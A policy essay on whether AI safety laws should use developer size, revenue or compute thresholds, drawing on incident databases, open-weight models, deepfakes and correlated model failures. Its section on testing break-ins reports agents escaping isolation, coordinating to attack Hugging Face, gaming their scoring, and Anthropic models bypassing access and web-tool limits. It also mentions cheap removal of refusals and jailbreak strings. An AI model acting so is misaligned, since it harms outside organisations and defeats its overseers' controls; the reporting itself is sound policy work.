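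Revenue thresholds are a problem in laws about catastrophic risk. Harm from everyday accidents follows the number of users most closely, and revenue is a fair guide to that number. But under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve mass casualties or enormous damage in a single incident. Five thousand separate accidents costing $10,000 each don't meet that definition. A fault that affected millions of users at once might, and so might a weapon built with help from a model with hardly any users.

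The example assumes that the small developer already has an equally capable model. The case for size thresholds is stronger if the large developer gets a dangerous ability a year earlier, because it is then the only source of that danger for the year, and everyone has that year to prepare. The large developer can also afford to run many more agents, so spending is a better guide than revenue to the risk from internal testing.

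### Break-ins during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

A serious incident of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and was running with weaker safeguards than its public products.

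Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tests involving tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 went on to join the attack. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

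OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. OpenAI says they did this by pooling work and computing power from separate tests.

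The incident is good evidence that a large research budget can itself create dangers. A 30-person company would struggle to pay for tens of thousands of persistent agents at once. But the model behind most of the attack had no customers, so it supports a spending threshold more than a revenue threshold. Under the three state laws, a frontier developer with little revenue could run an equally large testing programme and would have to report it to the state only after a critical incident.

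OpenAI also expects the advantage of size to shrink. It warned that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same partner had built all four tests, so better controls at a supplier might have prevented the incidents.

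Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

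Another case shows why the developer's size can be the wrong thing to measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic made the model, but the institute ran it and controlled its internet access. A small company running the same test could have caused the same harm.

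None of these accounts describes damage close to the states' definition of a catastrophe. They show that large developers can lose control of their models, and that a developer can endanger outsiders without releasing a model. Nobody has searched small developers' records in the same way, so the accounts can't establish that large developers have such incidents more often than small ones.

### Incident data by developer

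Public databases of AI incidents seem to offer a broader comparison. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists OpenAI and Meta as the developers with the most reported incidents since 2015, with 14 and 10 percent of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers. The developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents, and many of those developers could be small companies.

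*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI, which was outside the main sample, was linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet, Google's parent. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among the companies outside the sample. All of these companies are large, which is consistent with the argument for size thresholds.

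But the databases mostly count what journalists and the public notice. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflects how people report incidents more than how often incidents happen, and that the media reports come almost entirely from English-language outlets. *Whose Risks Count?* also says the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Greater public interest may also explain some of the increase in the AI Incident Database's annual count, which rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

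Small biases in how incidents are recorded can compound into a large one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four steps before an incident enters a database. Someone must recognise that AI caused the harm, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If a large developer's incident had an 80 percent chance of passing each step and a small developer's had a 40 percent chance, the database would record 41 percent of the large developer's incidents but less than 3 percent of the small developer's, a sixteenfold difference.

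Large developers also find more incidents because they look harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection uncover more violations. For example, Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth break-in. After finding that case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A small developer might not have kept or searched such records.

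Large companies also have a reason not to disclose incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, a company's record of harm it has caused could help people sue it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A rich company has more to lose from such lawsuits and may hide more of what it finds. This probably doesn't cancel out the extra attention large companies receive, but it means their true number of incidents is uncertain too.

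Counting incidents also gives a rude chatbot the same weight as a fatal accident. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but people disagree about how severe they are. In a pilot study of ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure is imprecise because the study covered so few incidents.

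A fair test would also have to account for how much people use each model. If one developer has a thousand times as many users as another and a hundred times as many incidents, it does more harm in total but a tenth as much per user. Total harm matters when a regulator decides where to look first, but harm per user is a better sign of which developer is careless.

The state laws could produce somewhat better data, because frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, even those the press hasn't covered. But smaller frontier developers face no fine for not reporting, and developers below the compute threshold don't have to report at all.

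## Open-weight models and small fine-tuners

A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually stays below every threshold described so far. It has little revenue and a small research budget, and its own training run uses a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. But another company may have spent heavily to train the original model. If the start-up can do serious harm with that model, moving a size threshold up or down won't solve the problem.

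### What a modifier inherits

A base model's weights contain the results of its expensive training. If a model has learned chemistry or how to find errors in software, every copy has the same ability. Someone who fine-tunes a copy pays only for the changes, which is why DeepSeek could adapt one of Meta's Llama models so cheaply.

Safeguards are easier to remove from a model than abilities are. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer filter requests or ban users, but it can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release. This training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves much of its knowledge intact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily.

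Someone who fine-tunes a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even training on ordinary, harmless examples could make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. A law firm that fine-tuned a model on contracts might never notice, because its lawyers would have no reason to ask about weapons.

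Some open models have few working safeguards to begin with. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder reported that the model helped with hacking tasks without refusing. Moonshot can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

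Suppose *n* people modify a model independently, and each has the same probability *p* of causing some serious harm. The chance that one particular modifier doesn't cause it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The combined risk is close to *n* × *p* while *n* × *p* is small. For example, a hundred modifiers who each have a one in 10,000 chance create a combined risk of about 1 percent. The risk approaches 100 percent as the number of modifiers grows.

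| Number of modifiers | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A large developer with a 5 percent chance of causing the same harm would be as dangerous as about 513 modifiers who each have a one in 10,000 chance. A regulator might reasonably ignore any one of those modifiers but would be wrong to ignore all 513.

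Most modifiers of open-weight models are harmless, but a few are not. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 modifiers have no chance of causing a given harm, and each of the other ten has a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one causes the harm is then 65 percent, close to the 63 percent it would be if all 10,000 had a one in 10,000 chance. Making all 10,000 fill in a form would do little good unless it made those ten more careful or helped the regulator find them.

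The formula also leaves out what the modifiers have in common. If the base model can't help with a particular attack, and fine-tuning can't cheaply add the ability, nobody who modifies it will succeed. Let *q* be the probability that the base model is capable enough to be dangerous. The overall risk becomes:

*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

If *q* is 20 percent, *p* is one in 10,000, and 100,000 people modify the model, the risk is almost exactly 20 percent. Halving the number of modifiers barely changes the risk, but halving *q*, by testing the base model more carefully or holding back a dangerous one, cuts it to 10 percent. So if a model is likely to be popular, a regulator can reduce the risk more by influencing what is released than by reducing the number of people who modify it.

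This calculation fits harms where one success is enough, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The harm from sexual deepfakes grows with each victim, so the expected number of victims matters more.

### Sexual images of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share models, for image models modified to produce pictures of particular real individuals. They collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", a tag used almost entirely for models that imitate real individuals. They also gathered 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models, from both sites. They left out rarely used models, then labelled the rest by hand.

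The study found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, which people had downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models examined more closely, 96 percent targeted women. Many had tags or descriptions suggesting their makers intended them for sexual images, which both websites prohibited.

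Fine-tuning an image model to make deepfakes of a particular person could take as few as 20 pictures of them and about 15 minutes on a good home computer, so almost anyone can become this kind of developer. A threshold of $500 million, or even $5,000, would exclude most of them.

The study can't show how many abusive images people made. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, and they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Some people may have downloaded many models, or downloaded one and never used it. But a single model can produce an unlimited number of images, and the study didn't count models that people share privately.

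Offenders also use AI to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Those numbers don't show how many of the videos came from modified open models. The charity reported in 2023 that offenders were running openly available image models on their own computers, where no company could monitor them.

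The deepfake evidence is the strongest of the three kinds considered here, because the harm is already happening on a large scale. It doesn't establish that small modifiers can cause a catastrophe, and thousands of separate abuses don't meet the state laws' definition of one. But they are a good reason for a legislature to have other policies on AI harm besides its frontier AI law.

### Biological tools from research groups

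Many AI tools for biology come from universities and research institutes. They learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of general text, and scientists use them to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that the same abilities could help someone engineer a virus that evades people's immunity. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that these tools also pose a different kind of danger from chatbots. A chatbot might explain known science to a novice, while a specialised tool is more likely to help a trained biologist do something new.

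In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools. They assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and put 13 in the category of greatest concern, including eight that were fully open. Epoch AI had earlier reviewed more than 350 biological models and found that only about 3 percent had any safeguards.

The index measures potential for misuse, not actual attacks. An attacker would also need to make the organism in a laboratory and get it to work, and a computer-generated design may fail. The low number of safeguards is less alarming because many of the models Epoch reviewed could probably do little harm. The eight open tools in the highest category are better evidence of a gap.

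The three state laws don't cover biological tools because these aren't general-purpose models, and most use far less computing power than the laws' thresholds. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order tried to cover such tools with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Revenue would be a strange way to sort these developers. A large research university may take in well over $500 million a year, while the group that built the tool may be a professor and a few students. Whether the developer counts as large would depend on whether the revenue test applied to the university or the group.

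### What modification adds to a language model

A crucial question for general language models is whether a small developer who modifies one can do more than remove its refusals. Many derivatives are no more capable than their base model, and some are worse at everything except the task they were trained for. If no derivative is more capable than its base model, a careful developer can estimate the danger of every derivative by testing one model before release.

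OpenAI tried to do this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. As well as testing the version OpenAI planned to release, they trained versions to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and in hacking, then compared these with other open and closed models.

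Even the deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both areas. Gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it didn't greatly advance the open frontier. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test is much better than checking whether the official version refuses. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than a typical modifier, so its result is reassuring about what small fine-tuners could do at the time. But OpenAI was testing its own product and set its own standard for what was acceptable. The study also can't account for better training methods or tools developed later, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if these appear.

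A derivative can be much more capable than the model it came from. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, while the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot got this increase by spending heavily on reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, which a three-person start-up could not afford.

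These cases suggest that removing safeguards or teaching a model one person's face is cheap, while adding a broad new ability is expensive. Small fine-tuners are therefore most dangerous when the base model already has a harmful ability and only its safeguards prevent people from using it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing material, even when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of it. By this measure, filtering worked more than ten times as well as existing safeguards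 added after training.

The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, and an attacker might do this by connecting a model to a search tool. 6.9 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in a late stage of general training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

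Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of them, compared with 81 percent for the released version. So the filter removed 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57-point increase since K3.

Filtering seems to have worked better for biology, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly. This may be because a model can learn to write ordinary English without reading about dangerous viruses, but learning to program well also teaches it much of what it needs to break into programs. If so, a developer can't remove hacking ability without making the model worse at the programming customers want it for.

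AISI later tested the filtered model on simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed the hardest network.

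According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to push forward the most advanced hacking abilities available anywhere, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is reasonable if attackers can already use those closed models nearly as easily, but less convincing if safeguards on the closed models stop many attackers.

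Moonshot's standard also loosens as closed models improve. If they improve every few months, an open-weight developer can always follow the rule and still publish a more dangerous model each time. OpenAI's comparison with existing open models has the same problem, since each release raises the baseline for the next one. A fixed limit on an open model's capabilities would avoid this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

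### How far open models lag

The time between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open one determines how long a dangerous ability stays with developers who can monitor its use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by taking an open model's score and finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

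Other estimates are longer, especially for hacking.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI reports an average across several months, while Raschka looks at the best open model on one day. An average can hide a lot of variation, because the lag grows until someone publishes a better open model and then falls suddenly. Barry based his estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, before Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights. The hacking estimates also use different tests. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was about four months behind on AISI's 70 short tasks. It was almost seven months behind on longer simulated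 attacks, though AISI considers those weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

The choice of test can matter even more. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One explanation is that developers can train, deliberately or by accident, on questions similar to those in a public benchmark. Raschka adds that the lag might be longer than it looks, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

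AISI's July study found that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by less than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Its later test of K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has since stayed about the same, while both open and closed models have become more capable. Open models can therefore become more dangerous even if the gap does not narrow.

### Whether a few months are enough

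Defenders of open models argue that this lag gives people time to prepare. A software company can use the best closed model to find flaws in its code, fix them and send the fixes to customers before an equally capable open model appears. AISI makes a similar point, though it says the time is short and urges organisations to strengthen their security now.

This works only if organisations install the fixes. A web browser may update itself within days, but a hospital may depend on equipment that nobody can update without stopping treatment. For some threats, a few months also makes very little difference. If an open model became able to help design a dangerous virus, governments would probably need years to develop new vaccines and build the factories to make them.

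Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this with a model months behind the frontier, so a long lag between frontier and open-weight models gives no protection.

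Open models are also cheap to run. AISI compared the cost of two models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts make at least one success more likely, as does having more people modify the models.

None of this shows that open models have already caused a wave of attacks. An unusual number of serious software flaws became public in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes this as a sign that AI's cyber risks have begun to materialise. But he also thinks the strain on security teams may mean the system is working, as more people find and fix flaws. We can't tell from the number of flaws found whether attackers or defenders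 are benefiting more, or whether they used open models.

### Benefits and existing crimes

Any limit on open models would reduce their benefits. People can run them without sending private data to another company, adapt them to unusual tasks, and keep using the same version for years. AISI points out that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to the weights. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

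Some users could not get what they need from a closed model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants offline. Open models also put pressure on prices. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much.

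These benefits are a strong argument against putting heavy duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, and most of the models' makers had probably done nothing dangerous. The argument is weaker against testing a powerful base model before release, because a cassava app doesn't depend on a model that can break into corporate networks. Some security researchers do depend on such models.

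Opponents of new rules also point out that many of the worst uses are already crimes. Making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers is illegal, whatever tools the criminal uses. Punishing the person responsible avoids burdening the many people who fine-tune models for good reasons.

Criminal law works best when the police can identify offenders and the threat of prison deters them. Neither condition holds reliably for somebody who modifies a model at home and shares it under a false name. Deepfakes show the limits of prohibition, because the models that Hawkins and colleagues found were spreading despite the websites' own rules and governments' attempts to restrict the images. The law also had gaps, since Britain then banned sharing such deepfakes but not making them, and the United States had no federal ban on making them.

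Punishment after a catastrophe comes too late to help the victims. A small fine-tuner also can't pay for much of the damage and has less to lose than a large company, so the prospect of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. This reason to worry about small developers has no close parallel in the usual case for relaxing rules for small banks.

### The decision to release

Small developers can modify a model only after someone else has published its weights. A regulator has one model to examine and one company to talk to before release, but might have to find thousands of modifiers afterwards. Few organisations can afford to train a general model close to the frontier, so the decision to release one falls to large developers, and harm may again seem linked to size.

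Open-weight models restore part of the case for rules that scale with a developer's size, because a large developer's decisions can create or prevent harm well beyond its own customers. Moonshot's choices about training data affected everyone who later downloaded K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI was able to estimate what modifiers could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating the company also makes sense for these models, since no later owner of a copy can undo the decision to release it.

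But the link is to research spending, not revenue. A developer with rich investors can train a powerful model and give it away while earning very little.

Compute thresholds have missed many important releases. Epoch AI has training estimates for eight open-weight models that OpenAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published between May 2025 and January 2026. All eight estimates are between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the states'. One of the models, Kimi K2.5, scored about the same on Epoch's capability index as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch roughly estimates used 86 times as much training compute. Newer models such as K3.1 Pro may have used much more, but Moonshot gave no total in its announcement.

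The link to size is also much weaker outside general language models. Stability AI was a start-up when it released Stable Diffusion, as was Black Forest Labs when it released Flux, and a university group can publish a biological tool. For these models, a regulator that looked only at the richest companies would miss the original release as well as later modifications.

An American rule would also not cover foreign developers, and several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, their best model is about three months ahead of the best American one. If an American regulator stopped Amazon from publishing a model, people could still download a stronger one from Moonshot, so the rule would prevent little harm. It would prevent more if an American company were about to publish the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because no substitute would yet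 exist.

Even then, the regulator could delay the spread of that ability only until another developer reproduced and published it. A release rule is most useful when people can use the extra time, for example to fix vulnerable software, and when the regulator acts before the first copy leaves the developer's servers.

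## Do small developers fail together?

Small developers that build on the same base model may inherit the same flaw. They would then tend to fail together, as small banks often have. For AI, the evidence comes from data on which models people build on, experiments on how often models make the same mistakes, and a few security incidents.

### One hundred developers

Suppose 100 small developers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If their failures are independent, an average of one developer fails per year, and a year with ten or more failures occurs less than once in ten million years.

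Now suppose that all 100 developers build on one base model. Each year, this model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that brings down every product built on it, and nothing else ever goes wrong. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 100 developers fail. The average is still one developer failure a year.

The table adds a case in between, in which ten developers build on each of ten base models that fail independently. It also shows the expected damage if one failure alone costs $10 million. In the last row, damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so two failures in a year cost four times as much as one.

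| | Independent developers | Ten base models | One base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Almost zero | Almost zero | 1% |
| Expected yearly damage if failures simply add up | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
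| Expected yearly damage if it grows with the square | $20 million | $109 million | $1 billion |

If the damage from each failure simply adds up, correlation doesn't change the average total, though a government might still fear a year when many developers fail at once. Correlation raises the average only if failures do more damage together than they would separately. How much more is an empirical question, and the square in the last row is just an illustration.

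Real developers share only part of their risk, but even a modest amount of sharing is enough to make large joint failures a realistic possibility. Suppose half of each developer's 1 percent annual chance of failure comes from the base model and half from the developer's own mistakes. The chance that all 100 fail together then falls from one in 100, as it would be if they shared all their risk, to one in 200. Even this lower chance is tens of thousands of times the chance that at least ten of 100 independent developers fail in the same year.

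### How many firms share a model

People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can tag it with the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these tags to see which of about 1,500 leading open language models people were building on. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the starting point for 1 percent of new modified models in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

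That looks close to the single base model in the example, but Qwen is a family of many models, with 66 in its third generation alone. Models from one company probably share some training data and methods, so they may share some flaws, but a backdoor in one model's weights would not necessarily be in the others. The count also gives a derivative with six downloads the same weight as one with a million users.

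Downloads are less concentrated. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, including image and speech models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Concentration fell steeply after 2022, when hobbyists began adapting image models in large numbers, and started to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 percent of downloads. The most downloaded model, DeepSeek-R1, had less than 3 percent.

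Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Longpre and colleagues credit each download to whoever uploaded that copy of the model, so their 14 percent leaves out many copies of the same models uploaded by others.

Many of those copies come from intermediaries. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for more than 22 percent of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. They convert other developers' models into formats that run more easily on ordinary computers. A careless or malicious change at one of these groups could affect people who thought they had chosen quite different models. The groups don't need to train a large model to do this, so a compute threshold is unlikely to cover them.

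### How often models make the same mistakes

Sharing a base model matters only if the products built on it fail in the same way. The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

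On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the second, which mostly has questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the subject, applies the 60 percent figure to all of the more than 350 models, but it comes from the 71.)

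Shared origins explain some of this. On the second leaderboard, two models with the same underlying design agreed about 8 percentage points more often, and two from the same company about 7 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A small firm that switches from one good model to another may therefore keep many of the same errors.

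A model from Google and one from Writer, another company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them, so a regulator who relied on companies' own descriptions of their models would have treated these two as unrelated.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards and challenged this kind of result. Models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both miss the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

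But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which then seemed hardly correlated. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so testing whether models fail independently requires a judgement about what independent models would look like.

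A hundred products may fail together because they were built on the same base model or because the task was hard for every model. The cause makes little difference to someone harmed by the failures, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because spreading firms across more base models helps only in the first case.

Comparing models two at a time can also miss how often they all fail together. Suppose three developers each fail in half of all years, and any two fail together in a quarter of years, as independent firms would. All three might fail together in a quarter of years, in an eighth, or never, and the figures for pairs would be the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured joint failures directly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed together 5.2 percent of the time, compared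 with the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations.

That result comes from only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 percent. It still suggests that a regulator who looked only at pairs would underestimate the chance that everything fails at once.

Commercial AI systems showed a similar pattern before today's language models. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine systems for text, images and speech from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one company improved its system, the change mainly helped people whom its competitors' systems already served correctly.

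All these studies count wrong answers, most of which aren't serious failures. A tendency to miss the same mathematics problems doesn't show that an attacker could break a hundred products with the same method.

### What survives fine-tuning

The most relevant experiment would give several firms the same base model, let each fine-tune it on its own data, and check whether the resulting models fail on the same cases. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues describe a preliminary version in *Generative AI Governance*. They obtained records of 1.17 million job applications to eight American firms and identified 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one firm. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 on each firm's past decisions and compared the copies with simpler statistical models trained for the same purpose.

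The simpler models were about as accurate as the fine-tuned copies of Llama. But the copies, unlike the simpler models, tended to wrongly reject the same applicants at different firms, even after training on eight different sets of data. Krishnan and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect, and Llama 2 is an old and small model, so the result supports the idea of inherited errors without showing how common they are.

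Ways round a model's safeguards can spread too. In a 2023 study, Zou and others found strings of text that a user could add to a forbidden request to make a model answer it. Krishnan and colleagues, who cite the study, describe the weakness as common to all the safety-trained language models of the time. If so, a firm could not have avoided it by choosing a different base model.

Distillation might pass on a stronger model's mistakes to a weaker one, along with its abilities. The two models would then have the same weakness even though they share no weights, and the tags on Hugging Face might not record the connection. Any estimate of how many firms depend on one supplier would need to account for how often this happens and whether distillation passes on dangerous behaviour as well as ordinary errors.

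### The attacks on LiteLLM

Firms can share software as well as models. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets developers use more than 100 language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the website where Python programmers usually get such tools. The malware searched for passwords, cloud-computing keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

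PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. The attackers had first tampered with Trivy, and this exposed the token they needed to publish a release in LiteLLM's name. A firm that installed LiteLLM was therefore also relying on Trivy, which it might never have heard of.

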